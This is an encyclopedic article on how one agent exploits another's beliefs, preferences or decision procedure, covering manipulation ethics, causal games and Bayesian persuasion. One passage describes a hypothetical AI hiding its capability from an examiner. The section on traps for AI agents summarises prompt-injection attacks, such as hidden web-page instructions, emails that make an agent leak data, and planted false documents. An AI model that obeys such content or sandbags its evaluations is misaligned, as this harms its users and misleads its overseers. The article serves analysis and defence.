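# Exploiting another agent's beliefs, preferences or decision procedure

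## What it means to exploit an agent's beliefs, preferences or decision procedure

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it believes and wants, such as a person, a firm, a chess program, or software that trades on its owner's behalf. One agent can sometimes profit by causing another to choose badly. For example, a swindler might deceive someone with a forged letter, and a casino might rely on a gambler's habit. The agent that gains is the exploiter, and the agent that loses is the target.

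Two bodies of work are relevant here. The first is philosophical writing on manipulation between people. Medical ethicists took up the topic early, because a patient's consent seems worthless if the doctor obtained it by manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) names a 1986 history of informed consent, by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, as one of the earliest sustained treatments. The second is decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, which provides a model of the agent being exploited.

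### The three parts of an agent

That model has three parts. An agent's world model consists of its beliefs about the world, including its beliefs about other agents, in the form of probabilities. Its preferences rank the possible outcomes, and a utility function U turns the ranking into numbers that also record how much more the agent wants one outcome than another. Its decision procedure is the rule that takes it from beliefs and preferences to a choice, and the way it learns from experience belongs here too. The standard rule is to pick the action a with the highest expected utility:

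EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum is over every possible outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to o if it does a. P comes from the agent's world model and U from its preferences. The decision procedure is to compute this sum for each action and choose the action with the largest sum.

Hardly any real agent does this calculation. People act out of habit for most of the day, and nobody has found a table of utilities inside a language model. But an agent's behaviour can still be described in terms of beliefs, preferences and a decision procedure. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, argues that an AI system's objective need not correspond to any visible part of it, so long as treating the system as if it pursued that objective predicts its behaviour well.

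### One contract, three attacks

Suppose a seller offers a buyer a contract that is worth +10 to the buyer if it is good and −10 if it is bad. Declining is worth 0. The true chance that the contract is good is 0.3, so accepting is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4 to the buyer on average. The seller gains 5 if the buyer accepts, whether the contract is good or bad, and nothing if the buyer declines. A buyer who believes the chance is p values accepting at 20p − 10, and so accepts only if p is above one half. A buyer with accurate beliefs declines.

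The seller can target the buyer's world model by forging a reference from a satisfied customer. The buyer's estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.8, accepting now seems worth +6, and the buyer signs. Its preferences haven't changed and its arithmetic is correct, but it is reasoning from false premises.

The seller could instead change the buyer's preferences and leave its beliefs alone. Over some weeks, it gives the buyer a taste for closing deals, which adds 6 to the value the buyer places on signing any contract. The buyer knows that this contract will probably turn out bad, but signing is now worth −4 + 6 = +2 to it. It therefore signs, competently pursuing ends that are not its own.

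The last attack targets the decision procedure. The seller persuades the buyer to adopt the rule "accept what peers accept" and then points to peers who have accepted. The buyer still puts the chance at 0.3 and dislikes bad contracts as much as before, so it would get −4 if it calculated the expected value of accepting. But it applies the rule instead, so its choices no longer follow from its beliefs and preferences.

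| Attack | Chance the buyer believes | What accepting seems worth to the buyer | What accepting is worth by its own lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | −4 | −4 (it declines) |
| Forged reference | 0.8 | +6 | −4 |
| Implanted taste for deals | 0.3 | +2 | −4 |
| "Accept what peers accept" | 0.3 | no calculation | −4 |

The last column judges each choice by the target's own lights, which is the standard that matters most here. This means using the true probabilities and the preferences that the target held before the exploiter interfered. If we used the probabilities that the target believes instead, the forged reference would look like a favour worth 6, and if we used the target's new preferences, the new taste would look like a favour worth 2. Philosophers dispute which preferences should have this authority, since people are sometimes glad that their tastes have changed. The loss of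 4 is an expected loss. Three times in ten the contract succeeds and the buyer gains 10, but the seller has still exploited the buyer in those cases.

If an honest third party tells the buyer the true chance, the result depends on the attack. The buyer with the forged reference recalculates and declines. The buyer with the implanted taste already knew the true chance and will defend the purchase, because it is a real gain by the buyer's new preferences. The buyer with the peer rule also knew the chance but never used it, so someone has to get it to do the calculation. An investigator who looks for exploitation by asking targets whether they regret their choices will therefore tend to miss the attack on preferences.

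One attack can also exploit more than one part of an agent. If the buyer adopted the peer rule because the seller lied about how carefully the peers had checked, the seller deceived the buyer first. The test is whether the buyer keeps the rule after learning of the lie.

### Altering a part, or taking advantage of it as it stands

In each of these cases the seller changed the buyer, but it could have caused the same loss of 4 by finding a buyer who already had the right flaw. The seller needs no forged reference if the buyer already believes 0.8, and it needs only the peers if the buyer already copies them.

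The case is different if the buyer had always enjoyed closing deals and the enjoyment really was worth 6 to it. Accepting is then worth +2 by the buyer's own preferences, and the seller has not exploited it. An exploiter can use an agent's existing preferences against it only where they conflict with one another. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each trade, can end up with the item it started with and less money.

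Ready-made decision rules are worth exploiting partly because they often work well. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that people accept most testimony at face value, and that relying on a mental shortcut is rational where the cue it uses tracks the truth. For example, signing a contract because peers signed theirs takes little effort and is usually the right decision if the peers read what they signed. An exploiter can use this rule by choosing a case where the peers didn't read their contracts, or by supplying the peers itself.

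Silence is hard to classify as either altering a belief or taking advantage of one. A seller who says nothing to a buyer whose belief is already at 0.8 hasn't changed that belief. Yet Kenton and colleagues deliberately count withholding a signal as possible deception, because they expect an AI system to cooperate with its user. The philosopher Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), likewise includes the charity scam that collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes on salaries.

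Exploiting a flaw in an agent requires knowledge of that agent but, unlike altering part of it, leaves no change for an investigator to find by comparing the agent before and after. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* accordingly lists exploitability (how easily others can exploit an agent and whether it protects itself) separately from the agent's own ability to persuade, coerce and deceive. It adds that exploitability may depend heavily on what an agent assumes about strangers.

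### What exploitation is not

One agent exploits another when it alters the other's world model, preferences or decision procedure, or takes advantage of a fault in one of them, and as a result it gains and the victim loses by the victim's own standards. Several familiar kinds of influence meet part of this definition.

Honest persuasion changes the target's beliefs, just as the forged reference does. Suppose a different contract has a true chance of 0.7, which the buyer underrates at 0.3. The seller produces a genuine inspection report, which raises the buyer's estimate to 0.7. The buyer now values accepting at +4, which is its true value. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, so manipulation is one kind of persuasion. It calls the honest kind rational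 persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny.

Exploiting an opponent differs from outplaying it, though both produce a winner and a loser. If a rival outbids the buyer for a good contract, the buyer is worse off, but its beliefs were true, its preferences were its own and its reasoning was sound. A useful test is whether the winner would still gain if the loser had no fault in its beliefs, preferences or reasoning. A strong chess player beats sound opponents as well as careless ones, but a trick that beats one particular opponent and loses to everybody else depends on a fault in that opponent. The difference between outplaying and exploiting is a matter of degree, since a player who overlooks a checkmate has a faulty decision procedure too.

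Coercion changes the target's situation but not its beliefs, preferences or decision procedure. Suppose the seller credibly threatens to inflict a loss of 5 on the buyer unless it signs. Declining is now worth −5 and accepting −4, so the buyer is right to sign. It ends up as badly off as the buyer with the forged reference, though its reasoning is sound. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" and instead perverts how the person decides. Noggle compares altering someone's circumstances to herding sheep, and manipulating someone to riding a horse. If the threat is a bluff, however, the buyer signs because of a false belief, and the case is one of deception.

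The seller also had a fair option. It gains 5 and the buyer loses 4 if the buyer signs, so it could have paid the buyer 4.5 to sign, and each would have been half a point better off.

### Manipulation and the trouble with pressure

Noggle's account is the natural starting point for manipulation, partly because it treats belief, desire and emotion separately. He argues that these are a manipulator's three "levers", and that each has its own ideal. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to those relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should agree with the person's beliefs about what there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what is important. To manipulate someone is to try to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

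Exploiting an agent's beliefs, preferences or decision procedure covers much more than lying. In one of Noggle's cases, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack truthfully reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. In another, students supposedly trained the psychologist B. F. Skinner to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door, which gave him a desire that none of his beliefs supported.

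Noggle's levers only partly match the three parts of the decision-theoretic agent. Belief belongs to the world model. Faulty desires, as he describes them, involve both preferences and the decision procedure, because the fault is a mismatch between what someone wants and what they think they have reason to do. Emotion can distort any of the three parts by steering attention.

Noggle also uses a different standard, which is what the influencer takes to be ideal for the target. He chooses it because it keeps manipulation parallel to lying, which depends on what the liar believes, and because it means that influencers can always know whether they are manipulating. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, treats this as the most significant account of its type. If somebody else forged the reference and the seller passed it on in good faith, then on this account the seller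 has manipulated nobody, though the buyer still loses 4. Noggle's standard suits the question of blame, but whether the target lost has to be judged by the target's own standards.

Definitions that require intention are hard to apply to software. Klenk describes automated tools that test versions of a web page and adopt whichever sells most. The chosen version may be thoroughly manipulative even though nobody intended to trick anyone. Kenton and colleagues therefore define deception by its function. A sender deceives when a receiver registers its signal and responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is false. The benefit condition distinguishes deception from error, and for a trained system one can check it against the training objective. By this test, the seller with the second-hand forgery does deceive. Other frameworks define these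 terms differently, but in all of them deception works through false belief, and most treat it as one form of manipulation.

The standing objection to Noggle's account is that it leaves out pressure. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are textbook examples of manipulation, yet the target often sees what is happening and believes nothing false. Noggle replies in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, that is, against its own judgement of what is best. On this view, giving in is also a mistake, and manipulation in general is the attempt to get someone to make a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an open question whether the claim about akrasia will convince, and cites doubts from Shlomo Cohen, who has proposed a rival account.

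Suppose the seller in the contract example nags until the buyer signs. If an end to the nagging is worth more than 4 to the buyer, signing is the better option and the buyer has made no mistake. The seller has made refusal worse, which is mild coercion. If an end to the nagging is worth less than 4, the buyer has signed against its own judgment, and the failure is in its decision procedure, as Noggle's reply says. His reply therefore handles the second case well, but anyone who wants to call the first case manipulation too needs a broader definition, such as that of Kenton and colleagues, who include pressure as a separate clause alongside bypassed deliberation and faulty mental states.

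Manipulation and exploitation overlap but are not the same. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They hold that all manipulation involves the first, because it subverts the target's reasoning, but that the second may not occur. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has resolved to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping her resolution. She loses nothing by her own standards, so the friend has manipulated her without exploiting her. The seller who quietly accepts the signature of a buyer with a bad habit of copying its peers may have exploited the buyer without manipulating it.

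## Formal frameworks for classifying the attacks

The contract example sorts attacks by the part of the buyer that the seller targets. Researchers have published other ways to sort them, based on a model of planning, a causal graph, the target's losses, and the working cycle of AI software. These classifications match for some attacks and differ for others, and none is complete.

### Attacks on an agent's ability to plan

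*Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, in which agency is the ability to choose one's own goals and make effective plans to achieve them. Computer scientists turned this theory into the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent has beliefs about the current state of the world and desires for how it should be. The agent selects a goal from its desires, and its intentions are its partial plans for reaching that goal. Swarup lists six ways an adversary could reduce such an agent's agency.

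| Attack | What the adversary does | What it hits |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Stops the agent's actions from succeeding | The plan |
| A2 | Interferes with planning, so that the agent fails to find effective plans | Planning |
| A3 | Steers the agent towards desires and goals that suit the adversary | Desires |
| A4 | Makes the agent think its desires are unachievable | Beliefs |
| A5 | Stops the agent forming true beliefs, by misinformation or by making it worse at telling good information from bad | Belief formation |
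| A6 | Changes the environment so that only bad options remain | Available options |

The implanted taste for deals is a clear case of A3. The peer rule is A2, because the buyer would have chosen better if it had done the calculation. The forged reference is less obvious, but it fits A5, which includes misinformation. Although A4 looks like the natural class for a false belief, it only covers discouragement, and the forgery makes the buyer too hopeful.

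A5 therefore covers both a single forged letter and lasting damage to the buyer's ability to recognise forgeries. Exposing the letter undoes that forgery, but a buyer that can no longer recognise forgeries will fall for the next one. Swarup's example of lasting damage is the "liar's dividend". Once convincing fakes are common, a politician can dismiss genuine evidence of wrongdoing as fake, and the public struggles to judge who is right.

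A1 and A6 act on the agent's surroundings. The seller carries out an A1 attack if it intercepts the buyer's letter of refusal, and an A6 attack if it threatens to inflict a loss of 5 unless the buyer signs. Swarup's list therefore covers more than exploitation, and it doesn't require anybody to gain or lose. If the contract's true chance of being good had been 0.7, the forged reference would still be an A5 attack, even though the buyer would gain 4 on average by signing. Swarup adds that the same harms can occur without an adversary. For example, someone might train as a programmer and then find that AI coding tools have sharply reduced the number of jobs, which is a case of A6.

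He uses the list to identify four gaps in the belief-desire-intention model:

- It can't yet handle the general case of many agents, which may be overlapping groups of people and organisations, allied with or opposed to one another.
- It leaves out how an agent perceives and reasons, which is what A2 to A5 attack.
- It doesn't require an agent to monitor its own agency, so an agent might go on making new plans while an adversary defeated every one.
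- It provides no measure of how much agency an attack has taken away.

Swarup wants a way to measure the effect of an attack, not a single number that would rank a doctor's agency against a lawyer's. He suggests drawing such measures from information theory. One candidate is empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. A1 would reduce empowerment, but the three attacks on the buyer would not change it, because the buyer can still sign or decline with the same consequences as before. The expected loss of 4 is easier to calculate, but it only measures the damage from one choice, and a buyer that can no longer recognise forgeries may lose nothing until the next seller arrives.

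### Where an attack enters a causal game

A causal game is a graph that shows what influences what among several agents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to combine game theory with the study of cause and effect. Chance variables represent what no agent controls, decision variables represent the agents' choices, and utility variables represent what each agent gets. An arrow into a chance or utility variable marks a causal influence. An arrow into a decision variable shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

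The contract example has five variables: the contract's quality, the reference, the buyer's decision, the buyer's utility and the seller's utility. Quality influences the reference, and the buyer observes the reference but not the quality. Suppose 30 of every 100 contracts are good, and honest references are favourable for 28 of the good ones and 7 of the bad ones. A contract with a favourable reference then has a 28/35, or 0.8, chance of being good. The buyer's best policy (its complete plan for every situation it may face) is to sign if the reference is favourable and decline otherwise. This policy is worth (28 × 10 − 7 × 10)/100 = 2.1 to the buyer per contract offered.

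The graph so far doesn't show how the buyer arrives at its policy, so Hammond and colleagues give every variable an extra parent, called a mechanism variable. For a chance or utility variable, this is a parameter node, which holds its probabilities or payoffs, and for a decision it is a decision-rule node, which holds the agent's rule. Arrows run into the decision-rule node from the other mechanisms that the agent takes into account, such as its payoffs and the reliability of references. A rationality relation specifies which rules the agent might adopt in response to these mechanisms.

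The usual rationality relation is best response, in which the agent adopts a rule that maximises its expected utility, given what everyone else is doing. If every agent does this, the result is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. But a rationality relation can also describe an agent that settles for anything close enough to the best, or even one that always picks the worst action, so a causal game can include a target that reasons badly.

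The three attacks change different nodes in the graph. The forger fixes the reference at "favourable", whatever the contract's quality. The seller who implants a taste for deals changes the parameter node of the buyer's utility, adding 6 to the payoff for signing. The peer rule changes the buyer's decision-rule node, replacing best response with imitation. Since the new rule doesn't depend on the buyer's payoffs or on the chance that the contract is good, the arrows from those mechanisms to the decision-rule node disappear.

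Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, proved that any intervention in a causal game breaks down into four basic kinds: fixing an ordinary variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. The peer rule may need two of these, because the graph must include the peers' behaviour before the buyer can copy it. Mishra and colleagues want to design games that lead self-interested agents to behave well, while trying not to undermine the agents' ability to make their own rational choices. They remark that fixing an agent's decision rule is somewhat against the spirit of that work.

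The same part of the graph can also show a flaw that no attacker caused. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) describes a coin game in which Bob can't remember whether he has already moved, so a single decision-rule node has to serve both of his moves. If he leaves the coin at heads and later turns it over, he incurs a penalty of 2 and Alice gets a bonus of 2. Alice benefits from Bob's bad memory without changing anything about him. If Bob remembered that he had moved but not what he chose, the ordinary graph would be the same, and only the mechanism variables would distinguish the two cases.

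### Visible and hidden interventions

The effect of an attack can depend on whether the target takes it into account when choosing a policy. Hammond and colleagues considered only pre-policy interventions, which every agent can adapt to, and post-policy interventions, which no agent can adapt to. Mishra and colleagues later introduced a framework in which each agent can see a different set of interventions. They call an intervention visible to an agent if the agent can adapt its policy to it.

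If the forgery is hidden from the buyer, the buyer still signs whenever the reference is favourable, which is now always. It loses 4 per contract on average, and the seller gains 5. If the forgery is visible, the buyer knows that the reference carries no information, so it returns to its original estimate of 0.3 and declines, and neither side gets anything. The seller would then have done better with honest references, which lead to a sale 35% of the time and earn it an average of 1.75 per contract offered.

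With the implanted taste, by contrast, the seller needs the intervention to be visible, because a buyer that hasn't adapted its policy to its new payoffs declines as before. "Visible" here means only that the buyer's policy takes the taste into account. The buyer need not know where the taste came from.

The effect of a hidden intervention may vary because a game can have several equilibria. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system observes only whether the worker went. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy one 2. If someone forces the worker to attend and the system is not informed, the worker's expected payoff is 3.5 in equilibria where the system hires graduates, but can be as low as −1.5 in others, where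 it may reject them.

They contrast this with a visible lottery that sends half of all workers to university. Attendance is then unrelated to a worker's temperament, so the system's best policy is to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. Anyone estimating the harm from an attack therefore has to specify which equilibrium the agents were in and who could adapt.

### Can the target be wrong about the game?

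In an ordinary causal game, every agent knows the true parameters. Hammond and colleagues describe this as a common prior assumption, meaning that all agents start from the same probabilities, and leave relaxing it to others. The buyer can still be unlucky, since 7 of the 35 contracts with favourable honest references are bad, but its probabilities are correct. If the seller's choice of whether to forge is a decision in the game, then at equilibrium the buyer discounts the reference to account for the seller's policy. A forger may cost the buyer money on a particular contract but can't mislead it on average.

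Hidden interventions partly get around this. Mishra and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect. Each serves one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Someone tells Alice that both will go free if both cooperate, but reverses this change before Bob chooses. Alice now believes that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, while Bob recognises only mutual defection.

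If Alice chooses between her two options at random and Bob defects, she serves 3.5 years on average instead of 2, and Bob serves 1 year instead of 2. If Bob had arranged the deception, he would have exploited her. But Alice works out her policy as if Bob saw the same game she does. The method doesn't separately represent what she thinks Bob believes.

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, represent such beliefs directly. A MAID is a multi-agent influence diagram, the type of graph underlying causal games. Their extension contains a set of subjective models, one of which is marked as correct. Each subjective model consists of a diagram of the game and, for each agent, a probability distribution over the subjective models. Since those models also contain beliefs, the structure can represent what one agent thinks another believes, and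 so on without limit. The only condition is that agents know their own beliefs.

In their example, a human examiner tests whether an AI system reports its capability honestly, and will deploy it only if it does. The system believes it is taking a test for dangerous capabilities, in which the examiner can't see its true capability and will deploy it only if it appears weak. A highly capable system therefore hides its capability. The examiner can see its true capability, so they know the report is dishonest and refuse to deploy the system. This outcome isn't an equilibrium of either the real game or the game the system believes it is playing.

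The forged reference fits this structure well. In the correct model, the reference is forged, the chance that the contract is good is 0.3, and the seller knows both facts. The buyer is certain of a different model, in which the reference is genuine, the chance is 0.8, and the seller believes both of these things.

The extra freedom makes behaviour harder to predict. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that Nash equilibria exist under the usual conditions, but consider them often unrealistic when agents don't share a prior. They prefer to cut off the chain of beliefs about beliefs at a finite depth and work up from the bottom, with each agent responding as well as it can to what it expects the others to do. They also note that the structure as a whole isn't a graph. No arrow runs from the forgery to the buyer's prior belief in references, so showing how a seller first created that trust requires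 comparing the structure before and after.

### Influence that leaves the target worse off

Another approach classifies attacks by their effect on the target rather than by how they work. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, an informal summary of a research paper, first defines an influence incentive. At a Nash equilibrium, an agent has an influence incentive over a variable if the variable would have been different had the agent followed a suboptimal policy, whichever optimal responses the other players chose. An influence incentive over a target's action is a manipulation incentive if it lowers the target's utility, and a cooperation incentive if it raises that utility.

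The peer rule qualifies as manipulation because the seller gains by changing the buyer's decision and the buyer's expected utility falls from 0 to −4. The forged reference also qualifies if the buyer trusts references. But the definition assumes a Nash equilibrium, so it has the same difficulty with false beliefs. A buyer that expected the forgery would ignore the reference. To model the deception, one has to hide the forgery from the buyer or give the buyer its own subjective model.

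The implanted taste shows a more serious problem, because the definition assumes that the target has one utility function throughout and gives opposite answers when that function changes. Signing is worth +2 and declining is worth 0 under the buyer's new utility function, so the seller has made the buyer better off and has a cooperation incentive. The buyer loses 4 under the old function, so the seller has a manipulation incentive. The post's main example, a game about vaccine production, avoids this problem because the manipulator interferes with what an AI assistant learns about a person's preferences, while the preferences stay the same and provide a fixed standard.

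Adding a parameter node doesn't solve this. A seller could give the buyer a taste worth 6, or a government could pay the buyer a subsidy of 6 for signing. Both add 6 to the same payoff, but only the subsidy leaves the buyer better off by its original preferences. Mishra and colleagues use this kind of intervention to represent taxes and rewards.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a way to distinguish the two cases, though they introduce it for a different reason. They treat utility as a function applied to the variables in the graph, not as a variable itself. In their example, one agent wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer. The two utilities are logically related, so drawing them as separate effects would be misleading. In the contract example, a subsidy changes a variable (the money the buyer receives), while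 a new taste changes the function. One can then judge the same outcome by both the old function and the new one.

This requires knowing the agent's old utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour doesn't generally reveal its utility function. For example, an agent that is indifferent to everything acts rationally whatever it does. The post on manipulation incentives proves that if a manipulator can make a target behave in any way at all, and doesn't care which targets end up with which behaviour, an observer can learn nothing about a target's preferences from what it does. This holds even if no manipulation takes place, as long as the observer can't rule it out. An investigator who suspects an attack on an agent's preferences therefore needs evidence of those preferences from before the attack.

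The definition also covers many cases that aren't exploitation. It includes coercion, because a threat to inflict a loss of 5 makes the buyer sign and leaves it worse off than if there had been no threat. It also includes ordinary competition, because when a rival outbids the buyer for a good contract, the buyer withdraws and is worse off. A commenter on the post objected that the definition would classify all communication as manipulation, since every action lowers somebody's expected utility, but then narrowed the objection to communication with groups. The narrower objection seems right. An honest announcement that a contract is good helps most buyers, but one who had hoped to get it cheaply may drop out when the price rises. Requiring a fault in the target's beliefs, preferences or decision procedure would exclude most of these cases.

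### Traps for AI agents

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies attacks on language-model agents, which are language models that act through tools, messages or trades on someone's behalf. These agents read web pages, emails and files that strangers may have written. A trap is content designed to manipulate, deceive or exploit an agent that comes across it. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI* describes the paper's six classes of trap, each of which attacks a different part of the agent's operating cycle.

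| Class | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions on a web page that the agent reads but a human visitor doesn't see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Emotional or authoritative-sounding text that distorts the agent's conclusions |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False documents in a collection that the agent consults |
| Behavioural control | Action | An email that causes the agent to release confidential data |
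| Systemic | Networks of agents | A fake financial report that causes many trading agents to sell at once |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human supervisor | Misleading summaries, or so many requests that the supervisor approves them without care |

Suppose the buyer is a language-model agent. The forged reference is semantic manipulation if it works by sounding authoritative, and a cognitive state trap if the seller plants it among the documents the agent consults. The resulting false belief is the same in both cases. The peer rule is semantic manipulation if the seller persuades the agent to adopt it. If the seller also supplies the peers, the attack looks more like a systemic trap.

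The implanted taste has no class of its own. The nearest is the cognitive state trap, since a seller could plant a false record that the agent's owner enjoys closing deals. But the record would give the agent a false belief about its owner's preferences without changing its aim of serving the owner. When an agent acts for somebody else, an attack that seems to change what it wants may instead change what it believes.

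Sorting attacks by where they strike helps a defender decide whether to filter incoming pages, protect the agent's memory or check its actions before they take effect. It helps less in working out what the target lost. Attackers can also combine traps, so one attack may belong to several classes. Franklin says researchers have demonstrated attacks of every type, but according to The Decoder the paper describes human-in-the-loop traps as largely unexplored, and many categories lack standard tests. The six classes are therefore better evidence of what attackers could try than of how often they succeed.

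Other taxonomies fill some of the gaps. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists an agent's goals and state as a separate component, and classifies attacks by whether the agent is interacting with a person, a tool, its environment or another agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) identifies 284 attacks and sorts them into eight classes. Some target how an agent manages its goals and divides up tasks, but the largest class, with 70 attacks, concerns the tools agents use.

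*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) separates attacks on belief from attacks on planning. Its "breadth" attacks insert false passages into the material an agent retrieves, while its "depth" attacks plant fake links that lead the agent's search in circles or to dead ends. The measure for breadth attacks doesn't count an agent as misled if it recognises its uncertainty and declines to give a verdict, so it distinguishes acquiring a false belief from failing to answer.

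### Where the frameworks agree and differ

All four main frameworks can accommodate the forged reference and the peer rule, though sometimes only with extra assumptions. They differ most on the implanted taste. Causal games also place the taste and the threat at the same node, although the taste changes the buyer and the threat changes only the buyer's circumstances.

| | Six attacks on agency | Causal games with mechanism variables | Manipulation incentive | AI agent traps |
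|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for sorting | Part of the planning agent, or its surroundings | Where the intervention enters the graph | Effect on the target's utility | Part of the operating cycle |
| Forged reference | A5 | Reference variable, hidden from the buyer | Counts, if the buyer trusts references | Semantic manipulation or cognitive state |
| Implanted taste | A3 | Parameter node of the buyer's utility, visible to the buyer | Counts by the old utility function but not by the new one | No class of its own |
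| "Accept what peers accept" | A2 | Decision-rule node | Counts | Semantic manipulation or systemic |
| Threat of a loss of 5 | A6 | Parameter node of the buyer's utility, visible to the buyer | Counts, compared with no threat | No class of its own |
| Must the target lose? | No | No, but the payoffs show whether it does | Yes | No |
| What it cannot express | How much agency the target loses | Differing beliefs about the game, unless one adds subjective models; whether a payoff changed because of the target's tastes or its circumstances | How the influence works; which utility function to use if the target's has changed | A change in the agent's own preferences; the size of its loss |

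## Theory: altering what the target believes

One agent can profit by changing another's beliefs without lying, and the other may lose nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far such influence can go when the receiver is fully rational and knows what the sender is doing. This result is a useful baseline because any further loss must come from a mistake by the receiver.

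### Persuasion without lies

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. Both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example by deciding which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the result honestly. The best investigation for the prosecutor always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 if the defendant is innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

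The seller in the contract example can do the same. It publicly commits to report "good" whenever a contract is good, and with probability 3/7 when it is bad. Out of 100 contracts, the 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones get a "good" report. A buyer who hears "good" applies Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(good | "good") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

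At 0.5, signing is worth 0 to the buyer, the same as declining. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers, so the buyer signs 60% of contracts. Its expected payoff stays at 0, while the seller earns an average of 3 per contract offered. A seller who didn't want to rely on this assumption could use 0.42 instead of 3/7, which lifts the buyer's belief just above 0.5 and still sells 59% of contracts.

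No other reporting rule would earn the seller more. A rational agent's belief after a report must on average equal its belief before the report, a condition that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. Here the buyer's belief is 0.5 six times in ten and 0 four times in ten, which averages 0.3. Since the buyer signs only at a belief of 0.5 or more, it can sign at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes plausibility is the only limit rationality places on the beliefs a sender can produce.

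The seller gains because the buyer switches from declining to buying once their belief reaches 0.5. A "bad" report lowers the belief from 0.3 to 0. This doesn't hurt the seller, because the buyer would have declined anyway. A "good" report raises the belief just enough for the buyer to buy.

The seller has not exploited the buyer. An agent that understands how a report was produced can always ignore it, so on average the report can't leave the agent worse off than no report would. The buyer would still do better with fully accurate reports, because it would sign only the 30 good contracts and gain an average of 3, while the seller would earn 1.5. The persuasive rule gives the whole benefit to the seller, but hard bargaining could do the same.

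### When the seller breaks its own rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or conceal the result and that the receiver knows the reporting rule. Suppose instead that the seller secretly reports "good" every time, while the buyer still trusts the announced rule. The buyer applies Bayes' rule correctly but with a false model of the seller, so it signs every contract and loses 4 on average, as with the hidden forgery.

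*Dynamic Information Manipulation Game* (Liu and Zhu, 2023) studies this kind of hidden interference over many steps. The target makes a series of decisions using observations it believes are genuine, but a manipulator secretly generates them. The target follows the same policy it would without the manipulator, so the manipulator affects its actions only through those observations. The manipulator can't change how the hidden facts are distributed, just as the seller controls the reports but can't make more contracts good. Liu and Zhu point out that one observation at each step is enough for the target to choose an action, but not enough to verify that the observation is genuine.

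A buyer can partly protect itself by watching the seller's record. The announced rule should produce "good" reports 60% of the time, so a seller who always says "good" would soon stand out. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, ask what a sender can do undetected if the receiver sees only how often each message occurs. In their example, a used-car dealer announces the same rule, and again 30% of the cars are good. The dealer can fail every good car and pass an equal number of additional bad ones instead, so that it still passes 60% of its cars but every car it passes is bad.

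In the contract example, this swap would harm a trusting buyer more than reporting "good" every time. The buyer would sign only the bad contracts, 60 in every 100, and lose an average of 6 per contract offered.

| Reporting rule | Contracts signed | Buyer's average payoff | Seller's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always accurate | 30% | +3 | 1.5 |
| Announced rule, followed honestly | 60% | 0 | 3 |
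| Secretly "good" every time | 100% | −4 | 5 |
| Secret swap of good and bad contracts | 60% | −6 | 3 |

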